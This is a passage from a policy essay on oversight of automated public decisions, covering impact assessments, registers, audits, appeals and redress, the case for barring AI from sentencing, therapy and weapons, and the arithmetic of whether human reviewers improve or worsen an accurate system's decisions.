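Public approval can't settle everything an agency owes an individual. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) argue that people who make decisions about others owe them due consideration. They say the main objection to opaque systems is that using them sometimes violates this duty.

Part of an agency's duty is to judge a claimant accurately, take account of available evidence, and leave out evidence that it would be wrong to use. If a consultant's letter in her file describes how often she falls, and the software never reads letters, the agency has failed to consider her properly even if its overall error rate is low. The other part concerns what the agency does with the evidence. Two agencies that both believe a claimant has a 40% chance of qualifying can still treat her very differently if one asks her for more documents and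 the other refuses her to save money.

In an earlier talk, Basl, Behrends and Grant (2021) said that due consideration sometimes requires a transparent system, but that the kind and degree of transparency depend on what is at stake. The claimant can therefore ask whether anyone read the letter, which is a better question than how the model works. Human officials owe her the same consideration, so the standard is the same for them as for machines.

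The theory supports institutional oversight up to a point. A system's designers decide what evidence it reads and where to set the threshold for refusal long before a particular claimant applies, so somebody has to examine those choices in advance. But the agency owes its duty to the claimant personally, and a council's approval of software that ignored medical letters would not release the agency from that duty.

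### Impact assessments and registers

Canada has the best-known process for examining such choices in advance. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. An official's signature therefore doesn't exempt a system from the directive, although it can exempt one under European privacy law.

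Before launching a system, a department must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, and publish the results. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The percentage of risk points a system receives determines which of four levels it falls into, from little impact to very high impact. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points may deduct 15% from its risk score.

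That deduction can move a system to a lower level, with lighter requirements. A system with 130 risk points scores 77%, which is Level IV. With 62 safeguard points, its risk score falls to 110.5, or 65%, which is Level III. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in 2025, a Level IV system needed reviews by two outside experts and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. A Level III system needed a review by one outside expert and approval from the department's most senior official. At both levels, a person had to make the final decision.

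An assessment makes officials write down who could be harmed and how, and it gives critics a document to quote, but it can't show that the answers are true. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and when they don't know an answer, they are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option, which rewards them for not finding out. Departments also choose their own expert reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's (2025) guidance on peer review.

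Some institutions' assurances are circular. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model in the unemployment insurance programme describe software that selects claims for officers to recalculate first. When asked how it will keep the software to that purpose, the department begins by promising to follow the Treasury Board's rules, but those rules already require the assessment.

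Canada's immigration department has used the process most, with nearly half of the published assessments in 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. One of its systems sorts visitor visa applications by risk. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment of that system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasise transparency and safeguards, but the applicants couldn't tell how the department judged them, so they compared their results with strangers' and guessed at the criteria. Long waits also disrupted their lives in ways the assessment didn't adequately capture. People who post on Reddit may be unusually frustrated, but the comparison shows that a department can publish an assessment without telling applicants how it judges them.

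A public register has the simpler aim of letting people find out what systems exist. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to describe each tool, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how staff use its output. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. In January 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records, and the register did not show how many systems were missing.

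Canada's register, launched in November 2025, is much larger. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries describe what the technology does but give little information about how much discretion staff have, how they are trained, or how uncertain the outputs are. The researchers call the result "visibility without contestability". The government describes the register as an early version, compiled from existing records to gather feedback, so later versions may be better. A claimant could learn from the register that a system exists, but she would also need to know whether the system affected her claim and how often it is wrong.

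### Audits and certificates

An audit can check what a department says about itself. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which is independent of the government and has a legal right to inspect public bodies' algorithms, examined nine that were in use and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The others had problems that their owners had not fixed, including weak control over performance and a risk of bias.

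Private audits have a weaker record. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool favours applicants of different sexes and races. If it passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that chose people at random could score close to 1, the ratio for equal treatment.

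Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these audits in 2024 and found them on the websites of only 18 of 391 employers. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law gives employers considerable discretion to decide that it doesn't apply to them, and an outsider can't tell which of them decided correctly.

Unlike an audit, certification is required before anyone may sell or use a product for a given purpose. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that detects an eye disease caused by diabetes without a specialist reading the images. In a trial of 900 patients, the software correctly identified 87% of those with the disease and 91% of those without it. The authorisation covers a defined group of patients and a defined condition, and does not show how well the software would work elsewhere. The manufacturer also accepts legal liability for the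 diagnosis when a clinic uses the product as directed. This is useful evidence of the manufacturer's confidence in the software, because a company that expected many mistakes would be reluctant to pay for them.

Software used for public benefits in Europe will face an easier test. For this and most other high-risk uses, the EU AI Act lets the provider assess its own system and declare that it complies.

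### From refusal to repair

Some designers aim from the start to make decisions contestable, so that a person can challenge a decision and someone else can reconstruct how it was made. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) proposes designing the whole process for review, with records that let a court, regulator or other body hold the decision-maker to account. If someone is refused the home-care allowance, for example, a court could use the records to trace how the refusal came about.

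A claimant receives a letter saying that she has seven points and needs eight. It tells her that software calculated the total, lists the findings used, names the office responsible and explains how to appeal. One line reads "Needs help during the night: no". She remembers telling the assessor that her daughter gets up twice a night to help her, so she appeals by telephone.

A tribunal member who doesn't work for the agency finds the daughter mentioned in the assessor's report and raises the total to twelve. The agency pays the allowance from the date of the claim. It also pays the interest on the claimant's loan to hire a carer, because back payment alone would leave her worse off than if the agency had decided correctly.

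The tribunal also sends the case to the agency's technical staff, a step most complaints procedures would not take. The staff discover that a new assessment form stores night-time needs in a field the software doesn't read. They search the records and find that the agency refused 140 people because of this fault. Only nine of them appealed, and the agency could not have found the other 131 if it had kept only the final scores. It reopens all 140 cases, pays everyone who qualifies without asking them to apply again, and publishes an account of what went wrong.

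Michigan made no announcement when it changed the software that had been putting disabled people in the limited Plan First programme. Under the procedure just described, it would have had to make the fault public and look for everyone affected.

Compensation is often slow. Between 2013 and 2015, another Michigan system wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state fought their lawsuit for years, and Michigan's Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that they could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. A fund with fixed rates for common losses would pay much sooner, though it would compensate some people too little.

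Liability can also fall on the company that made the software. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove that a complex product was defective. Member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a claimant who loses only money because software wrongly refused her a benefit would have to rely on other law.

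### Where oversight fails

Critics say audits often check paperwork. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants for years with a certificate from the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which inspected its quality procedures on visits it announced beforehand. In 2010 French health inspectors discovered that the company had been filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone. An auditor of benefit software could make the same mistake by reading the agency's testing policy and never running the software. The remedy is to let auditors run their own test cases on the working system without warning. Canada's directive reserves a right to test proprietary software and to bring in outside auditors.

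Another objection is that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. An experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence of this. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Measuring pollution is simpler than judging an algorithm, but the experiment suggests that regulators can greatly reduce the conflict of interest by changing who hires and pays the auditor.

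Appeals do little good if few people use them. Private insurers in Medicare Advantage, an American programme mainly for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so most of the refusals that nobody appealed may have been correct. But if even a fifth of them were wrong, more than half a million mistakes went unchallenged.

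Independent tribunals in Britain have also for years found in favour of the claimant in around two-thirds of hearings about the main disability benefit, although officials made the original decisions, mostly without AI. Supporters of institutional oversight reply that an agency shouldn't wait for appeals. It can recheck a random sample of uncontested refusals and treat each successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. Writing about explanation in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) argue that individual rights have tended to overburden the people who hold them. They would therefore give more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and organisations that act on people's behalf.

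Weak enforcement is a harder objection to answer. In New York, the state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department that enforces the hiring law had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. The department had received only two complaints in two years. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some of the harms AI causes but none coordinates the work, which leaves some people without redress. The committee wants a dedicated regulator and strong sanctions.

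Agencies and companies may also resist scrutiny. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers who benefit from secrecy can be expected to exaggerate the risk that people will cheat a system once they understand it. They may even choose an opaque model where a readable one would perform nearly as well. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious when an agency withholds information it could disclose than when nobody can explain how a system works.

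Advocates of explanation also object that people need reasons to contest a decision. A tribunal can partly avoid this problem by deciding the claim again from the evidence, without asking why the software refused it. But the claimant still has to judge whether an appeal is worth the effort and what evidence to bring, and she can't do that if the letter gives only the result. Institutional oversight therefore can't replace explanation entirely, but it can reduce how much is needed. The letter about the home-care allowance, for example, needed only the findings, the points and the threshold.

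Courts depend on reasons too, and often on a person having had them. Huggins (2021) points out that Australian judges have treated a human mental process as part of what makes a decision valid, while many automated decisions involve little or no human thought. In 2018 a majority of Australia's Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had reached a conclusion on the matter. So the taxpayer, who had relied on the letter, couldn't hold the office to it. Huggins concludes that both the legal doctrine and the regulations need to change.

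The appeal body may also start using AI. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) warns that officials may approve reasons written by a language model. He discusses Nevada, which arranged for AI to draft rulings on unemployment appeals for human referees to check. If the referees approve the drafts without working through the evidence, a claimant who appeals a machine's decision will in practice have the appeal decided by a machine too.

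## The view that some decisions should not be delegated

Nevada could have avoided that outcome by keeping AI out of its benefit appeals. Advocates of restriction think people should make certain decisions themselves, even when an AI has done well in tests, gives readable reasons and has passed an audit. Some hold this view because they distrust predictions about people's lives, and others because they think certain decisions need reasons that a model can't supply. Others believe that punishing or killing someone requires a person who will answer for it.

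### Deciding by predicting

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, where an institution then decides how to treat her based on that prediction. Michigan's Bridges falls outside their definition because it applies rules that already existed. So does a model that learns to imitate caseworkers' past decisions on the home-care allowance. Their definition would cover a model that predicts whether a claimant will fall into poverty and refuses her if the risk looks low.

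Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight with serious consequences. These include COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, and a tool that helps Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Developers usually promise that such systems are accurate, fair and cheap to run. Wang and colleagues list seven flaws that undermine those promises and can't easily be fixed by engineers.

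| Flaw | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions, bad decisions | The model predicts what will happen, not which response would help | Setting higher bail for a risky defendant can itself make reoffending more likely |
| Wrong target | Developers predict what they can measure in place of what matters | A health programme used patients' past costs to stand for their medical needs |
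| Different population | The training data describe other people or other conditions | Some courts use a tool whose training data had over ten times their own rate of violent reoffending |
| Limits to prediction | Lives depend on chance and on facts that no file contains | A formula using two facts about a defendant nearly matches COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Unequal errors | When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, no model can equalise every kind of error | COMPAS wrongly flags Black defendants more often than white ones |
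| Costly appeals | Giving people data, explanations and a proper review uses up the savings | None of the eight systems seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a decision |
| Gaming | People change what the model measures without changing what it stands for | Borrowers open store cards they don't need to improve their credit scores |

The first flaw is probably the most damaging, because an ordinary accuracy test can't detect it. Suppose a university's model correctly gives two students the same high risk of dropping out. One is failing her courses, and the other plans to move to another city. Extra tutoring might keep the first student enrolled but would do nothing for the second. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which the same four researchers wrote with a larger group, therefore argues for judging such systems as changes in policy. That would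 mean measuring what happens to people after an institution adopts the system, as a prospective trial does.

Flaws can also combine. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses any teenager who passes a driving test and whom a model predicts to have a low accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But the model gives better scores to teenagers from rich neighbourhoods, so families move there to improve their children's chances, and teenagers who pass start to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail can appeal, but nobody can tell them what to dispute.

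The evidence for the seven flaws is uneven across the eight systems. Wang and colleagues found signs of every flaw in every system, which makes 56 combinations. In 34 of these, the evidence is partial or circumstantial, meaning that it comes from a closely related system or from their own analysis. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool account for 12 of the other 22. Wang and colleagues plausibly blame the gaps on secretive developers and a lack of research, but their case is still much stronger against those two tools than against, say, the life insurance model they studied.

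Several of the flaws also affect human decisions, since a judge who sets bail is making a prediction. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. They therefore propose a presumption against these systems, not a ban. Developers would have to show how their system avoids each flaw, instead of critics having to prove harm every time. Wang and colleagues would demand the most from governments, from decision-makers people can't avoid, and from systems that impose burdens such as detention.

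For scarce goods such as university places, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Choosing by lottery means accepting that nobody can reliably rank the candidates near the cut-off. A lottery would suit bail much less well, because defendants in similar positions have a strong claim to similar treatment.

### Decisions that need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, instead bases the limit on whether a decision needs an explanation. He thinks it is a mistake to require AI itself to be explainable, because the need for an explanation depends on what is being decided, not on who or what decides it. A father can reasonably ask his daughter why she hit her brother, but she needs no reason for starting to dance. A bank owes a rejected applicant an explanation whether a person or a program rejected her. If a machine-learning model can't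 give one, Robbins thinks the bank shouldn't use it for that decision, though it could still use ordinary software that applies considerations people have chosen, like the home-care points table.

Robbins thinks that requiring a model to explain its decisions leads to a catch-22. An explanation helps only if somebody can tell acceptable grounds from unacceptable ones. But if a loan officer already knows that debt and income are acceptable grounds and that height is not, the bank could write the acceptable grounds into a program and do without machine learning.

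The catch is weaker than it looks. The bank may know that debt and income matter without knowing how much weight to give each. Machine learning could help it estimate those weights from past loans and set them out in a short points table that anyone could read, of the sort Cynthia Rudin recommends. People can also recognise a bad reason, such as a postcode standing in for race, without being able to list every good one in advance. Robbins deliberately sets readable models aside, so his argument succeeds only against opaque ones. Even then, it allows the arrangement Buijsman favours, in which a model only points an official to the evidence.

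Robbins's position allows a good deal of opaque AI. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and it was about 30 seconds faster. He says the worst it can do is miss a case, which leaves the caller no worse off than without it. In a footnote he mentions the danger that operators will stop suspecting a cardiac arrest unless the software detects one.

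### Acts that need a responsible person

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody may wage war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have tried to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could behave unexpectedly, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that nobody could justly be held responsible for the killing, and that armies should therefore not use such weapons.

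Critics reply that a commander who launches a weapon she can't predict is reckless, and can be held responsible for that. But if she is blamed for whatever the weapon does, she starts to resemble what Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the actions of an automated system she had little control over. It is fair to hold her responsible for what a weapon does only if she can foresee roughly what it will attack. Warships already carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and because their targets are predictable, it is easy to say who is responsible. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search for people over a wide area or a long time.

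A similar argument applies to punishment. The philosopher Antony Duff holds that punishment should communicate blame to an offender as a member of a moral community. On that view, a machine could calculate a prison sentence of the right length and still not punish properly, because nobody would have judged the offender and been ready to defend that judgement to her. Someone who thinks punishment exists only to deter crime has less reason to agree. Few people object when a speed camera leads to a fine with hardly any human judgement, so the argument has to be limited to serious offences, where blame matters more than the penalty.

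Better technology would at least partly resolve many of the objections that Wang and colleagues raise, but not Duff's, because he objects to the absence of a person rather than to the machine's mistakes.

### Five tests for drawing the line

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about a decision. Can anyone undo it? Do people disagree about what it should achieve? Can anyone find out afterwards whether it was right? Would one fault harm many people? Can the person subject to the decision go elsewhere?

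Delegating an irreversible decision requires stronger evidence, but irreversibility alone isn't a reason to prefer a human decision-maker, since nobody can undo a judge's mistakes either. When people disagree about values, developers may settle a political question without anyone noticing when they choose the model's target. If nobody can check the outcomes, there is no record of performance to rely on.

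The remaining two questions concern power. A harsh judge affects the defendants in her own court, while a faulty model repeats its mistake in every court that uses it. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, makes a related point about hiring. One employer's arbitrary rejection does limited harm, but if every employer uses the same system, the system can shut an applicant out of a whole field.

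Sentencing and the reading of breast-screening scans give very different answers.

| Test | Sentencing for a serious crime | Reading a screening mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Yes, nobody can give back years in prison | Partly: more tests can correct a false alarm, but a missed cancer may spread |
| Contested values | Yes, because deserved punishment, public safety and rehabilitation can conflict | Few about whether cancer is present, more about how many false alarms to accept |
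| Outcomes nobody can check | Yes, because no later event shows that four years was the right sentence | No, because biopsies and later diagnoses reveal most errors |
| One fault, many victims | Yes, if courts share a tool | Yes, if clinics share a tool |
| No exit | Yes | Usually no, because a woman can decline screening or may be able to ask for a radiologist |

The main concern with the scan is a fault that affects many women at once. The health service can look for such a fault by comparing a random sample of the machine's readings with radiologists' readings, and by counting cancers that appear between screening rounds. The Swedish MASAI trial counted these cancers among more than 100,000 women and found slightly fewer when AI supported the radiologists.

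Robbins reaches a similar conclusion about software that identifies cancerous moles. Dermatologists find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like, so he sees no reason to demand an explanation from a program that outperforms them. He says a positive result leads only to a biopsy, but this overlooks patients whose cancer the program misses, who get no biopsy. He also reports that one such program performed poorly on dark skin, which he rightly treats as a problem with its performance rather than its explainability.

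Sentencing does badly on all five tests, though some parts do better than others. Software could safely calculate release dates or look up the range that guidelines allow, since anyone can check the answer. A prediction of reoffending is partly checkable, but only against arrests, which depend on where the police look. But no experiment could show that a machine chooses better sentences when people disagree about what "better" means. The second and third tests should therefore carry the most weight in deciding what to forbid. The other three mainly determine how much proof and monitoring an institution should provide when proof is possible.

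### Where the law draws lines

The best-known list of prohibited AI uses is Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It forbids social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm, such as losing a benefit because of behaviour that has nothing to do with it. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing an imminent attack. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

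Article 5 also forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. A tool may still support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, though it can then be classed as high-risk.

American states have concentrated on particular services. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, says that AI may not deny, delay or modify health care on grounds of medical necessity, and that a doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision. A 2025 Texas law stops firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal and exercise independent judgement. These laws leave insurers free to automate approvals. Restricting only refusals is sensible from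 the patient's point of view, because a wrong refusal can harm her health, while the insurer bears the cost of a wrong approval.

Illinois has gone further with therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with a client's consent, for tasks such as analysing recorded sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect clients' emotions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. A Nevada law passed the same year forbids companies to claim that an AI system can provide mental health care.

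Courts mostly permit AI as an assistant but reserve the judgment for a judge. Under Italy's Law 132 of 2025, magistrates must make every decision about interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. The EU AI Act classifies tools that help judges research or apply the law as high-risk, and its recitals say that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". None of these rules would prevent a judge from signing a draft written by a language model if she had made up her own mind, and it would be difficult to prove that she hadn't.

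### Autonomous weapons

Governments have argued about the use of force for longer and agreed on less. They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. Its expert group had a mandate to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (CCW, 2025). In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly urged the convention's members to complete those elements "with a view to future negotiations". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

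On 21 November 2026 the member states told the group to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, but did not agree that it would be a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they will decide whether it will be binding only after the drafting is finished. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the failure to open formal treaty negotiations to Russia. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, but under the consensus rule a majority is not enough.

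The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It recommends banning those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it would require human supervision and limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and circumstances of use. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) set out what it thinks a treaty should contain, and ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states, three days before the decision, to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The ICRC's proposal fits Sparrow's argument fairly well. An automatic gun on a warship could remain legal, because its operators know what it will shoot at, while a drone that hunts for individual soldiers would be banned.

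The new mandate is limited progress. The experts now have to draft an instrument, not just list what one might include, but no new treaty will stop an army from deploying these weapons until states agree to a binding one.

### What restriction costs

Restricting delegation to AI can preserve human mistakes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate a model that ranked defendants by their risk of missing court. By their estimate, it could have cut missed appearances by up to 25% without detaining more people, or detained up to 42% fewer people without more missed appearances. Anyone who would ban the model has to justify the ban to the defendants who would be jailed because of it.

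This was a simulation, and it compared only ways of choosing whom to detain. Wang and colleagues would ask whether detention is the right response to someone who might forget a court date. In another New York study, Alissa Fishbane and colleagues (2020) found that text-message reminders cut missed appearances by about a fifth among people summoned for minor offences. Reminders might do less for defendants facing serious charges, but the result shows that courts have options besides a predictive model and an unaided judge.

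A ban can also take away the only help some people can get. Well over 100 million Americans live in areas that the federal government counts as short of mental health professionals. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either used a therapy chatbot called Therabot or joined a waiting list. The Therabot users improved more. For someone who can't find or afford a therapist, the waiting list is the realistic comparison. But the researchers monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in when necessary, which a company with a million users might not do. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence for supervised use than for letting anyone sell a chatbot as a therapist.

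Regulators' biggest worry about a ban is that institutions can evade it by calling the system advisory. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a program to help reject over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the program was meant to speed up payment and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. A law that only required a doctor to make the final decision might have changed little, since doctors were already signing the rejections. The word "solely" in the EU's ban on predicting crime creates a similar loophole.

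Legislatures can narrow these loopholes by regulating a system's influence rather than what it is called. The Texas law, for example, covers refusals that a system makes only in part, and Arizona's specifies what the doctor has to do. Regulators would still have to check how long reviews take, but if one took 1.2 seconds, they could conclude without asking what the doctor was thinking that the case had not been properly reviewed.

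A temporary ban partly answers the complaint about lost benefits. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without specific permission from the legislature. The next year it replaced that rule with one allowing police to use software that had been at least 98% accurate at identifying people in a federal evaluation, with minimal differences between demographic groups. The legislature thus specified the evidence it wanted, though accuracy on test photographs doesn't guarantee accuracy on blurred images from a shop's camera.

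A moratorium of this kind works only if the law lets researchers collect the evidence needed to lift it. Illinois could permit supervised trials of therapy chatbots and commit to reviewing the ban once the results are available. It would have to state beforehand which results would count, because otherwise companies would claim that any study was sufficient while opponents dismissed it as too small. An expiry date would also help, because legislatures rarely revisit a ban that affects only people who already had no access to the service.

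It is hard to say what test result would justify lifting a ban on AI setting the length of prison sentences. A moratorium would imply that the ban could end after a test, but nobody knows how to run that test. A legislature that wants judges to choose sentences should reserve that choice for them outright and defend it as a view about punishment.

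## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Legislatures that allow AI in high-stakes decisions usually want a person to check its output, or at least to be available when someone complains. They assume that this person will notice the machine's errors and, less openly, that she won't overrule it when it is right.

### What a reviewer adds and takes away

Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims for the home-care allowance and gets 95% of them right, which leaves 50 errors. A reviewer checks every claim and corrects 20 of the errors (40%), but she also wrongly overrules 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The expected total is now 58.5 errors, so her review lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.15%.

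Let *a* be the probability that the system is right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. Review raises accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

The left side is the share of all cases she corrects, and the right side is the share she makes wrong. This means *c* divided by *w* must exceed the number of correct outputs per error. A system that is right 95% of the time produces 19 correct outputs per error, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. The reviewer in the example is only about 13 times as likely.

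| System's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | *c* must be more than | Accuracy after this reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 4 times *w* | 85.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 9 times *w* | 91.3% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 times *w* | 94.15% |
| 99% | 10 | 99 times *w* | 96.4% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. She improves the results of the weaker systems but worsens those of the better ones, because a better system leaves her fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to overrule by mistake. In practice, *c* and *w* would probably change too. A reviewer who repeatedly sees a system succeed may overrule it less, which lowers *w*. But she may also stop looking for errors, and those that remain may be the hardest to spot.

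The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but an agency may reasonably disagree. Suppose the system refuses 300 of the claims, 30 of them wrongly, and the agency lets the reviewer change only refusals. With the same *c* and *w*, she awards the allowance to 12 people who qualify and about eight who don't. An agency that thinks a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful payment would accept that, and might accept it even if she awarded the allowance to about eight people who qualify and 12 who don't.

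### When the machine is better than the person

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. As MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports, people with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came in decision tasks, such as diagnosing patients or spotting faked videos. Combinations did much better at creating text and images.

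Those experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI in them is long out of date, but one pattern in the results still matters. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The arithmetic in the table above supports a milder conclusion. Final accuracy keeps rising as the system improves, but human review leaves it further and further below what the system would achieve alone.

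An experiment with chest X-rays shows that skilled people can fail to benefit from an accurate AI system. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past cases. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI system's estimate of how likely each disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists. Yet the radiologists' average performance did not improve when they saw the AI's estimates, although it did improve when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

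The radiologists did take the AI into account, moving their own estimates towards its estimates. They did better with its help when it gave a probability close to 0 or 100%, and worse when it gave one in the middle. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect pneumonia and also raises the AI's estimate, she learns less from that estimate than she would from a colleague who had examined the patient.

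Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that a hospital should leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output, and few to a radiologist with AI help. That would change if radiologists learned to combine the AI's output with their own assessment properly. The result also suggests that reviewers are most useful when they gather information the system lacks. A caseworker might do this by telephoning the claimant, since rereading the same file mostly repeats the system's work.

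People may undervalue the machine for different reasons. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, told Krass (2025) about another experiment, in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. They did so mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge, whereas the radiologists judged their own knowledge about right but underestimated the AI.

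Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found a loss in lie detection too. They asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. The researchers showed a verdict beside each account that appeared to come from a lie-detecting AI. They had made up the verdicts to be right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

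The researchers scored performance by the chance that a randomly chosen true account receives a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing scores 0.5. The better AI scored 0.90, and the people using it scored 0.76. The worse AI scored 0.54, and the people using it scored 0.57, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Participants especially resisted the AI's accusations of lying. On a 100-point scale, users of the better AI moved its "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points towards "true", but moved its "true" verdicts only about three points the other way. They resisted more strongly when the accusation was made with high confidence. This may reflect a reluctance to call a stranger a liar. But moving every rating the same distance towards "true" would have left the ranking of the accounts and the score unchanged, so people must also have lost some of the AI's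 ability to tell true accounts from false ones. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so a fraud investigator might behave differently.

### Following when they should object

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake, automation bias, which takes two forms. A caseworker may overlook a missing medical letter because the system raised no alert, or she may refuse a claim because the screen displays "income above limit" even though the payslip in front of her shows otherwise.

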